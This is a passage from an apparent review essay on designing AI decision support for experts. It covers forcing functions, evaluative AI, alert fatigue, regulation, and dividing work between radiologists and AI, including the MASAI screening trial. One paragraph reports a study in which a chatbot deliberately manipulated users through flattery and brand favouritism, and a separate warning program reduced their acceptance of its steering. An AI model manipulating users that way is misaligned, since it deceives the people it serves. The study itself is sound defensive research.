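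Forcing is harder to apply to long tasks, where the user has no single answer to accept or reject. Many AI tools now write a plan before starting such a task, so that the user can check for misunderstandings. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions make people read these plans more critically. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, for example a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

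People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who imagined a step failing. But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", so this comparison doesn't show that either exercise helps.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, is harder to interpret. It found that looking for assumptions cut the odds of a correct judgment by more than half compared with no exercise. The four groups ranked in the reverse order of the raw results, and the flawed plans appeared easier to judge, although participants had judged them less accurately. This may be because the analysis counted wrong judgments as right ones. If so, it would be evidence for the assumptions exercise, but as it stands the study is weak support for either side.

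### One skin lesion on two screens

Even with a forcing function, the AI gives reasons only for its own answer. Miller illustrates the problem with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. In his view, cognitive forcing just makes Bluster pause before speaking, while evaluative AI behaves like Prudence.

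He sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions that can be compared with an ordinary recommendation screen. Suppose a patient has a lesion on his back that is scarred and sometimes bleeds, but is also itchy and asymmetric and has recently changed colour.

The recommendation screen shows a diagnosis of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that seldom spreads, and lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence. The doctor looks at the lesion, finds all these features, and agrees. The explanation was accurate, but it left out the features that do not fit. If she asks why the AI did not suggest melanoma, a more dangerous cancer, it will give her reasons to prefer basal cell carcinoma.

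The evaluative screen lists seven possible diagnoses and puts three in bold as worth considering: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). It does not show which is most likely. The doctor thinks of basal cell carcinoma first, so she selects it. She sees the same supporting features alongside the evidence against it: the asymmetry, the itching and the recent change of colour. Asymmetry and changing colour are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so she opens that diagnosis next and compares the two before deciding how urgently to have the lesion removed. The case takes her longer, but she sees the reasons to doubt her first idea.

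Miller's case for this design is based partly on how good decision-makers already work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. A screen that shows a recommendation gives an expert little help in finding evidence against her own conclusion, especially if the AI agrees with her.

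The evaluative screen still influences her. The program selected the three diagnoses shown in bold, and if it had left out melanoma, she might not have thought of it. It also determined which features count as evidence and whether each counts for or against a diagnosis. An expert can therefore over-rely on an evaluative program even if it makes no recommendations.

One way for a program to sort the evidence is to calculate its weight. The usual formula compares how often a finding occurs in patients who have the diagnosis with how often it occurs in those who do not:

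weight of evidence = log [ P(finding | diagnosis) ÷ P(finding | no diagnosis) ]

Suppose that 30% of basal cell carcinomas bleed and 10% of other lesions do. The ratio is three, and its logarithm, which is the weight given to bleeding, is positive, so bleeding counts in favour of the diagnosis. If itching were half as common in basal cell carcinomas as in other lesions, its weight would be negative and it would appear in the column of evidence against the diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that applies this method to photographs of skin lesions.

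### Whether people decide better without a recommendation

Experiments on evaluative AI have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used weights of evidence to help people make a judgment without recommending an answer. People who used this approach were more accurate and relied less on the AI than those given recommendations or explanations alone. But they rejected good advice slightly more often than those given recommendations.

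*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants used 20 facts about each of four people to estimate how likely each person was to earn more than the median income, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. Different groups worked alone or received a recommendation, the evidence for and against, or both. Another group, the closest to Miller's proposal, had to click one button to see the evidence for and another to see the evidence against. Participants engaged with the evidence only superficially.

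The two experiments differed in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues' participants judged house prices from only six features and saw some of the evidence without asking for it. Kornowicz's participants had more to take in and could ignore the evidence. They also had little chance to learn how to use it, because they saw only four cases and got no feedback until the end. If evaluative AI works only when the evidence is simple and already on the screen, that is a serious limitation for medicine, where a patient's file can contain hundreds of facts.

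A later experiment suggests that the two kinds of screen can lead to equally good decisions but different kinds of mistake. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 members of the public sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than the others and took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

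To examine the mistakes, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they say yes. It uses two numbers:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes she accepts, and Z converts each share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means she distinguishes real themes from false ones better. A lower c means she accepts a theme on less evidence.

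For example, a doctor might suspect endocarditis in 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who do not. Her d′ would be about 1.7 and her c would be zero. A colleague who suspects it in 90% of the patients who have it and 35% of those who do not has almost the same d′, but his c is about −0.45. He is no better at recognising the disease, but he suspects it more readily, so he catches more cases and raises more false alarms.

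Compared with people who had no AI, c was 0.19 lower among those who received a recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also received an explanation. It was 0.09 lower among those who received evidence without a recommendation, but that difference could be due to chance. Recommendations apparently made people easier to convince, and explanations may have added to the effect.

This is not necessarily bad. Participants were cautious to begin with, and a doctor may be right to suspect endocarditis on slight evidence, since a blood culture does far less harm than a missed infection. The worry is that the screen changed how much evidence people required when nobody had decided that it should. Benk and Miller also report that expertise gave no protection, but they mean subject knowledge among members of the public solving word puzzles, which is weak evidence about dermatologists.

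### Evidence next to a verdict

Designers can show users both a verdict and the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed both to 208 people checking factual claims. For each of eight claims, the AI gave a verdict on whether the claim was true, along with its level of certainty. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two source documents in the same window, and then chose either to use the AI's verdict or to do more research.

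About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites, only 10% to 28% did so. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. They could often tell the difference, but the experiment can't show that the evidence was the reason, because everyone had access to it. Choosing more research also carried no penalty, whereas a doctor who wants to investigate further has to find the time.

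Written explanations did not change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they did reduce how much people read. The share of participants who opened every document was 83% without an explanation and 55% or 57% with one, depending on its type. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence. This did no measurable harm when the explanations pointed to specific passages in short documents, but it could if an explanation misrepresented a long file.

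Many expert decisions have no answer that anyone can check at the time. For example, intensive care doctors treating sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, have to decide how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure. Either treatment can save or harm the patient, and guidelines leave much of the choice to the doctor. Researchers have built programs that recommend a treatment plan, but *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) reports that no hospital has adopted them, partly because they do not fit the way doctors make these decisions.

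Sivaraman and colleagues propose breaking the AI's help into reasoning cues, small pieces of information that each advance the doctor's thinking. They designed eight cues, some of which point out what is unusual about the patient or show what colleagues did in similar cases. On one prototype screen, the doctor can select different treatment plans and see, for each one, the estimated risk that her patient will need a second drug and how often doctors chose that plan for similar patients.

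The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud as they used the screens on difficult cases. Some cues led physicians to consider alternatives, while others helped them resolve contradictions in the case or settle on a plan. Physicians most valued cues that told them something new about a decision that was theirs to make. They found help less useful on parts of the case they already understood, a common complaint about hospital warning systems. Think-aloud sessions can show how information enters physicians' reasoning, but not whether their patients would do better.

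### Where these methods fail, and who benefits

Some of the strongest evidence against forcing comes from psychiatry. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. Advocates of forcing would most want it to work for decisions like these, because a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or put another person in danger.

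Their own experiment casts doubt on the idea that people are safe from bad advice only if they think hard about it. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example with flattery or by favouring certain brands. Without help, participants accepted 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. When a separate program warned them at the moment of manipulation, the figure fell to 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, it was 63.0%, which was not distinguishable from either of the other results.

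With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the written response. But the plain warning worked even though it did not make people noticeably better at recognising manipulation, and 80% of all participants never reported any manipulation. A well-timed warning may therefore protect people without much reflection. This requires a second program that can detect the problem, and flattery is easier to detect than a wrong diagnosis.

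Users may also reject designs that demand more effort. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when its advice was wrong. Any dislike of the forcing designs was mild, though. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of five on average and the simple explanations 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the forcing designs significantly more complex. Paid participants in a 15-minute experiment have little reason to object to a short delay, but a doctor who faces the same delay with every patient may look for a way around it.

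Miller expects evaluative AI to have the same problem. He concedes that it is unlikely to reduce mental effort and that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, although only three people in an audience of more than 100 chose Bluster when he asked which imaginary friend they would rather consult. He recommends his approach only for important, infrequent decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. For decisions made in large numbers, he thinks recommendations may still be best.

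The benefits may also go mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues measured how often participants correctly chose both the ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong. Forcing raised the rate from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. In the psychiatric study, the techniques also failed particularly among participants who scored low on the trait.

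These figures make the pattern look clearer than it is. Both groups in the meal experiment improved similarly at spotting the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, and the gap appeared only when they also had to choose a replacement. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar difference in their hardest mazes and found none. Asking people to think harder may mostly help those already willing to, while everyone may benefit when a mistake is easier to see.

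### What regulators require

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have adopted parts of this argument. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises American clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so a tool that reads photographs of skin lesions would have to meet the device rules however it presented its results.

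The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces these rules, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The agency asks developers to describe in plain language how their software works, what data they based it on and how well it performed in tests. It has also reasoned that clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent, which would exclude much of the software that advises on sepsis from the exemption. Earlier guidance favoured programs that list several options over those that give a single answer. The 2026 revision relaxed this where only one option is medically appropriate, provided that clinicians can review the basis for it.

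The European Union's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices and some software that assists judges. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and overrule it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

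Both laws concern what a person is able to do. A program can pass the American test if clinicians can review its reasoning, even if none ever do. The European requirement goes further by naming the bias, but awareness alone may not achieve much. Lyell and colleagues had warned their medical students about faulty alerts, but most of the students' decisions were still wrong when the alerts were wrong.

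## The case for assistance that fits into the work without extra effort

Being able to review an AI's reasoning is little use to a clinician who has no time to do it. Suppose a doctor sees 40 patients a day and has to wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice on each, as one group did in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. She loses 20 minutes a day, and for most patients the advice is right and the wait gains her nothing. Sooner or later she will stop opening the program, and it will no longer catch her mistakes.

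People who argue this way see experts' attention as scarce and want designers to ask for it only when it is likely to change a decision. They do not necessarily want experts to accept advice without thinking. MYCIN's history supports them, because its long consultations helped keep it out of hospitals despite its accuracy. Designs that slow people down also risk going unused. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), a study of such designs, notes that forcing functions often make a system less usable.

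### How help reaches the expert

Designers first have to decide when help should appear. If it comes too early, the expert may fixate on the AI's answer, and if it comes too late, she may already have made up her mind. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, concluded from their experiments that a good time to help is when someone has a rough idea of what to do but is still weighing it. The blood-bank program commented at about that point, and the ICLR system did so too late.

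An AI can also offer help automatically or only on request. Help on request doesn't interrupt anyone, but the expert has to suspect that she needs it, and a doctor who has forgotten to order blood cultures won't know to ask. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that professionals typically prefer automatic warnings to tools in which they have to look up dangerous drug combinations themselves.

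If help comes unasked, the expert needs to see how urgent it is. AI Consult, the checker used in Kenyan clinics, shows urgency with colours. Other systems make serious warnings harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule-based program at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the program flagged 123,914 prescriptions at three levels.

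| Level of alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

Reminders took no effort but changed almost nothing. However, the hospital did not assign the alert levels at random, so the kind of problem flagged may explain part of the difference between them. Across all levels, 68% of prescriptions flagged for the wrong dose or frequency did not go ahead, compared with 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. The figures also show only that doctors complied with the program, and a doctor who has no choice will comply even when a rule is mistaken.

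The Shanghai system also shows what can happen when an expert does nothing. If a doctor defended a prescription and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object before the system let the prescription through. Pharmacists ran out of time in 295 of 1,384 cases. Blocking these prescriptions by default would have protected patients from more bad ones, but it would also have delayed good ones for other patients.

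The last choice is how much the expert has to type. A modern program can read the patient's record or listen to the consultation, which removes most of the typing that MYCIN required. But for the AI to comment on the doctor's reasoning, she still has to put it into words.

### How warnings become noise

People develop alert fatigue, a habit of dismissing warnings, when too many of the warnings are unimportant or false. The best-known example in hospitals is drug warnings, which clinicians override more than 90% of the time in some studies. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm.

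A high override rate does not prove that this has happened, because dismissing an irrelevant warning is the right response. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 warnings about drug combinations at American primary care practices. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

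Inappropriately overriding an alert can harm patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, cites a study that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Showing that the number of alerts causes inappropriate overrides is harder. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported less vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than ten. But nurses who get more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time.

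Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it reviews 1,000 decisions, of which 50 contain a serious omission. It finds 40 of the omissions and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound decisions. The share of its alerts that are right is:

correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

The checker catches 80% of omissions and leaves 90% of sound decisions alone, but a doctor who follows up its alerts finds nothing wrong about seven times out of ten, because sound decisions outnumber bad ones by 19 to one. In every 1,000 decisions, it flags 40 real omissions and 95 sound decisions. If the designers cut the false flags to 19 while still catching the same 40 omissions, the share of alerts that are correct would rise from about 30% to 68%.

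By the same arithmetic, better experts find a checker more annoying, because a larger share of its alerts are false. If only five decisions in 1,000 contained a serious omission, the original checker would find four of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so about 4% of its alerts would be right.

Designers can rarely remove false flags without losing some real ones. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a review published in 2026, describes this as a choice of threshold, where a system that catches more problems also tends to raise more false alarms and desensitise clinicians. Suppose the quieter checker finds only 30 of the 50 omissions. If doctors act on half of the noisy checker's 40 correct alerts and 80% of the quieter one's 30, they fix 20 omissions with the noisy checker and 24 with the quieter one. These response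 rates are invented, but they show how a checker that finds fewer omissions can lead doctors to fix more of them.

Clinicians do accept warnings that fit the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings, including 96% of those about patients with no record of taking such a painkiller before. They accepted only 40% when the patient had already taken one, presumably because they thought the patient could tolerate the drug.

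A large number of alerts does not necessarily make a system ineffective either. After pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray, alerts about it rose to 3,022 in May, from between two and four a month. Over the year, 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason were stopped. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. Tang and colleagues could not tell whether doctors had tired of the alerts.

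### An assistant that listens to the consultation

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee) reviews 21 studies of whether AI makes clinical work feel easier. Programs that listen to a consultation and write the notes generally reduced workload, at least for the volunteers who tried them first. Decision support had mixed results. A program that warned of sepsis in children raised clinicians' workload scores from 43 to 57, while a well-designed guide for treating children roughly halved the mental demand. The reviewers had very low confidence in the evidence on decision support, which came from only three studies.

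A newer kind of assistant listens to a consultation and advises the doctor as it happens. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 family doctors in Madrid. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose whether they had the assistant's help in each one. The assistant transcribed the conversation and showed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to consider. The doctors did not have to type anything or request help, and they could ignore what it showed.

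At the end of each consultation, the doctors listed up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The assistant may also have helped them list the correct diagnosis first, but that gain could be due to chance.

To measure overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant on consultations where doctors could not see its advice, which showed how often doctors would have made the same mistake anyway. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 38.8% of cases with the advice hidden and 55.8% with it shown. The assistant was wrong in only 98 consultations, so this 17-point gap could be due to chance, but it would be serious if it were real.

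Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, or about 35 seconds, perhaps because doctors read the suggestions and asked more questions. The doctors still rated their satisfaction at 4.46 out of five. Help that requires no typing or clicking still takes time to read, but experts may accept the extra time if nothing forces them to wait.

The trial probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary clinic. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred doctors from looking anything up, and the paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations. Doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant in the easiest quarter of cases and 43.9 points better in the hardest quarter. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers sorted the cases. They classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant got it wrong, and some of those doctors may just have been unlucky.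 If the pattern holds, an assistant that gave no advice in easy cases would be less intrusive and more accurate.

### How clients judge experts who use AI

Patients may notice that their doctor is using AI, and their reaction can affect whether she uses it again. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment, led by researchers at Penn State University, that gave 135 American adults a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex". The doctor recommended a common form of talking therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant. Participants found the recommendation more credible when the assistant agreed. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier.

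This gives doctors an awkward incentive, because a checker is most useful when it disagrees with them. The researchers suggest that a doctor could tell patients that one of her tools has highlighted some points to explore together, or explain why the AI might be wrong in their case. But Dr. Alex was a chatbot, and the effects appeared only among participants who found it human-like. Patients who know their doctor may be more forgiving.

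Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) compared automatic AI with AI that the expert had to ask for. They had 166 people imagine being patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots. In one version, an AI monitored the scan throughout. In another, the technician asked the AI to check it, and in a third he used a reference book. Participants rated his expertise at 5.71 out of seven with the automatic AI, 4.99 when he asked the AI and 4.61 with the book. The last two ratings were not distinguishable, so asking the AI did not measurably harm his reputation. Automatic checking improved it, perhaps because it looked like a routine safeguard.

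The advantage did not appear in an earlier study of academic advising, where the three arrangements received similar ratings. In both settings, people thought less of an expert who made mistakes, even though the mistakes were always corrected. The AI in the scanning video never raised a false alarm, and a patient who hears an automatic system wrongly correct the technician several times may find it less reassuring.

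### Why pilots refused to review every recommendation

Pilots who have to land somewhere other than their destination must choose an airport while dealing with the emergency, and they can choose badly. On a Hapag-Lloyd flight from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract, so the aircraft burned more fuel. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because it suited the airline better. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed short of the runway.

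In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed eight experienced pilots two mock-ups of a tool for such decisions. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other pointed out possible problems at each airport, such as bad weather, without ranking the airports. The pilots said they would not trust the tool blindly, but they refused to assess its reliability while making the decision. In an emergency, they had to talk to air traffic control, set a new course and gather information from several systems. Seven of the eight said they would use a tool only if they could rely on it.

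To check a recommended diversion airport properly, a pilot has to compare it with the others, which is the work she wanted help with. Pilots would rather learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses in training and on ordinary flights instead of checking each recommendation. But familiarity with a tool doesn't reveal which of today's recommendations is wrong. If nobody reviews them, the tool has to be reliable on its own, and the pilots themselves doubted that any system could cover everything that matters in a diversion.

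The demand for effortless help conflicts most directly with forcing functions, which are designs that make people think, during an emergency. An advocate of forcing functions would say that this is when a pilot should not accept the first plausible answer. The pilots would reply that they have no attention to spare for a program that makes them prove they are thinking. But some pilots in a later study wanted recommendations to appear only after they had made their own decision. One compared this to good cockpit practice, in which a captain withholds his own preference so that the first officer will give an independent opinion.

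### Saving the friction for certain cases

One compromise is to slow experts down only when the stakes are high. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes mandatory friction for weighty judgments with no single right answer, including those in medicine and the courts. It would prohibit friction in low-stakes searches and in decisions too urgent for a person to intervene. Doctors would not have to pause over every routine prescription, much as the Shanghai hospital reserved its mandatory alerts for under 3% of flagged cases. The proposal gives less guidance for a diversion or a case of sepsis, where either a mistake or a delay can kill.

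Another approach adds friction only when the model's uncertainty is high. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a yellow flag that appears beside a prediction when the model's uncertainty passes a set level. The expert still sees the prediction but has a reason to pause. This works only if the model's uncertainty reliably predicts its mistakes. When a wrong prediction has low uncertainty, no flag appears, and the expert may take that as a sign that the prediction is right.

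The AI could also withhold its doubtful predictions and leave those judgments to the expert. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this in a clinical task with several possible findings per case. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong ones overall, but people missed more findings that were present. If people take a withheld prediction to mean that nothing is there, withholding replaces one kind of automation bias with another.

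Some designers would let the system learn which warnings each doctor ignores and stop showing them. This would reduce interruptions, but almost a third of the overrides checked in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* were inappropriate, and a system trained on such overrides would learn to hide warnings the doctor needed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that this method, like graded alerts and compulsory explanations for overrides, has so far proved feasible only in single-site studies.

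### Helping with steps of the task

The other solution is for the AI to help with the steps the expert finds hardest, instead of giving her a finished answer to review. For example, one tool for pathologists points out the parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, but doesn't give a diagnosis. Its designers set it to flag even doubtful areas, so a pathologist who finds no tumour in them can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear too.

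*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Every pilot had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel details already filled in. Eight had only the table. Another eight also got recommendations once an emergency began, and eight got coloured hints about possible problems throughout the flight but no recommendations. The remaining eight got hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

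In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The AI recommended Hanover, which looked sensible but was filling up with other diverted flights. The AI had no data on traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the data in the table. Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, as did four of those with hints, three of those with both and one of those with only the table. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant.

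Hints therefore look safer than recommendations, but eight pilots in each group are too few to establish this. The hints also introduced their own bias. The system marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were safe. The fewest pilots overlooked the traffic when they had no AI evaluation, and 30 of the 32 said the most valuable feature was having so much information in one place.

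Recommendations did not save time compared with hints, either. When an engine failed, pilots decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average with any of the three AI versions than with the plain table. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this gap is weak. Many of the pilots with both had used the hints to plan for an emergency before it happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan, while those with only recommendations had to check the answer from scratch. A ready-made answer can therefore take more effort to use than smaller pieces of help given earlier.

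Language models can give this kind of help with less structured decisions. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment in which people chose investment funds for a client. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked people to write down their own plan and reasons, then commented on what they had overlooked. People who wrote a plan first had slightly better-diversified investments and made fewer trades. But they were evenly split over which assistant they preferred, and they found the recommendations more useful for fresh ideas.

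Writing out a plan takes extra effort. Some participants said that it helped them think, while others found it laborious. They sensibly suggested selecting the trades on screen and typing only their reasons.

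## The case for dividing the work or letting AI decide

The pilots refused to review every recommendation because checking one properly meant doing the work they wanted help with. Problems like this lead some researchers to think experts and AI should stop judging the same cases together. Some would divide the work between the expert and the AI, and others would leave the expert out wherever the AI is good enough.

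### Separate work for AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI in *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. They wrote that radiologists who see an AI's reading of a scan are prone to automation bias and to the opposite mistake of dismissing its correct findings, which they call automation neglect. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a 2025 press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

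Rajpurkar and Topol had evidence that radiologists trust AI both too little and too much. According to a summary of their editorial that a surgeon wrote for Kent Hospitals, radiologists reading chest X-rays in one study mostly ignored the AI when they disagreed with it, even when it was right. In another study, on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), wrong AI prompts cut accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. A forcing function might protect radiologists from wrong prompts, but in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues it seemed to make people reject more good advice too. Rajpurkar and Topol would rather radiologists didn't have to decide on each scan whether to believe the AI.

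They describe three ways to divide the work. In the first, the AI completes an early step and the radiologist takes over. For example, GPT-4 can write the patient history that accompanies a request for a CT scan. In one study, 99.5% of its histories included the patient's main cancer diagnosis, compared with 89% of the originals, and radiologists usually preferred them.

In the second, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI handles what follows, such as turning her findings into a structured report or a video that explains them to the patient. Unlike a critiquing system, the AI never comments on her judgment.

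The third is case allocation, in which some patients' scans go to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. An AI might clear the normal chest X-rays and pass on only the abnormal ones. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he finds this approach the most promising. Hospitals could also switch between arrangements. A trauma centre might have the AI read chest X-rays first overnight, but have doctors read them first when teaching trainees.

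Radiologists still rely on the AI when the work is divided. If the AI leaves an earlier cancer out of a patient's history, the radiologist has no reason to suspect anything is missing, and if it clears an X-ray with a tumour on it, nobody looks again. But dividing the work makes it easier to decide whether to trust the AI. The hospital can measure how often it is right about a given kind of scan and decide once, instead of leaving a radiologist to guess whether it is right about each one. The measured accuracy has to hold in daily use, so Rajpurkar and Topol want AI systems to earn responsibility in stages, as trainee doctors do.

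The editorial proposes the three models and calls for pilot programmes to test them. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that Rajpurkar co-founded a company that makes AI for radiology.

### One reader or two

The best evidence on case allocation comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The second catches some cancers the first misses. But breast radiologists are scarce, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to maintain double reading.

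The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), describes the procedure. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all scans at each level. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Radiologists could see the score from the start. They first read the scan without further help and then, if it scored 8 or more, looked at marks the AI had placed on suspicious areas. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they had instructions to call the woman back for more tests unless the AI was obviously wrong.

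Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a reduction of 44%. They also found more cancers. That alone would not prove that screening had improved, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening does not detect and which come to light before the next appointment or within two years of the last one. The final results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the detection rates from a review by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

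| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The drop in interval cancers, from 93 cases to 82, could be due to chance. The trial tested whether reading with AI was not much worse, defined as an interval-cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met that test. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would have done no harm.

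Other countries have seen similar gains in detection. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in Germany, compared with 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while radiologists' reading work fell by a third. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women screened may explain part of the gains.

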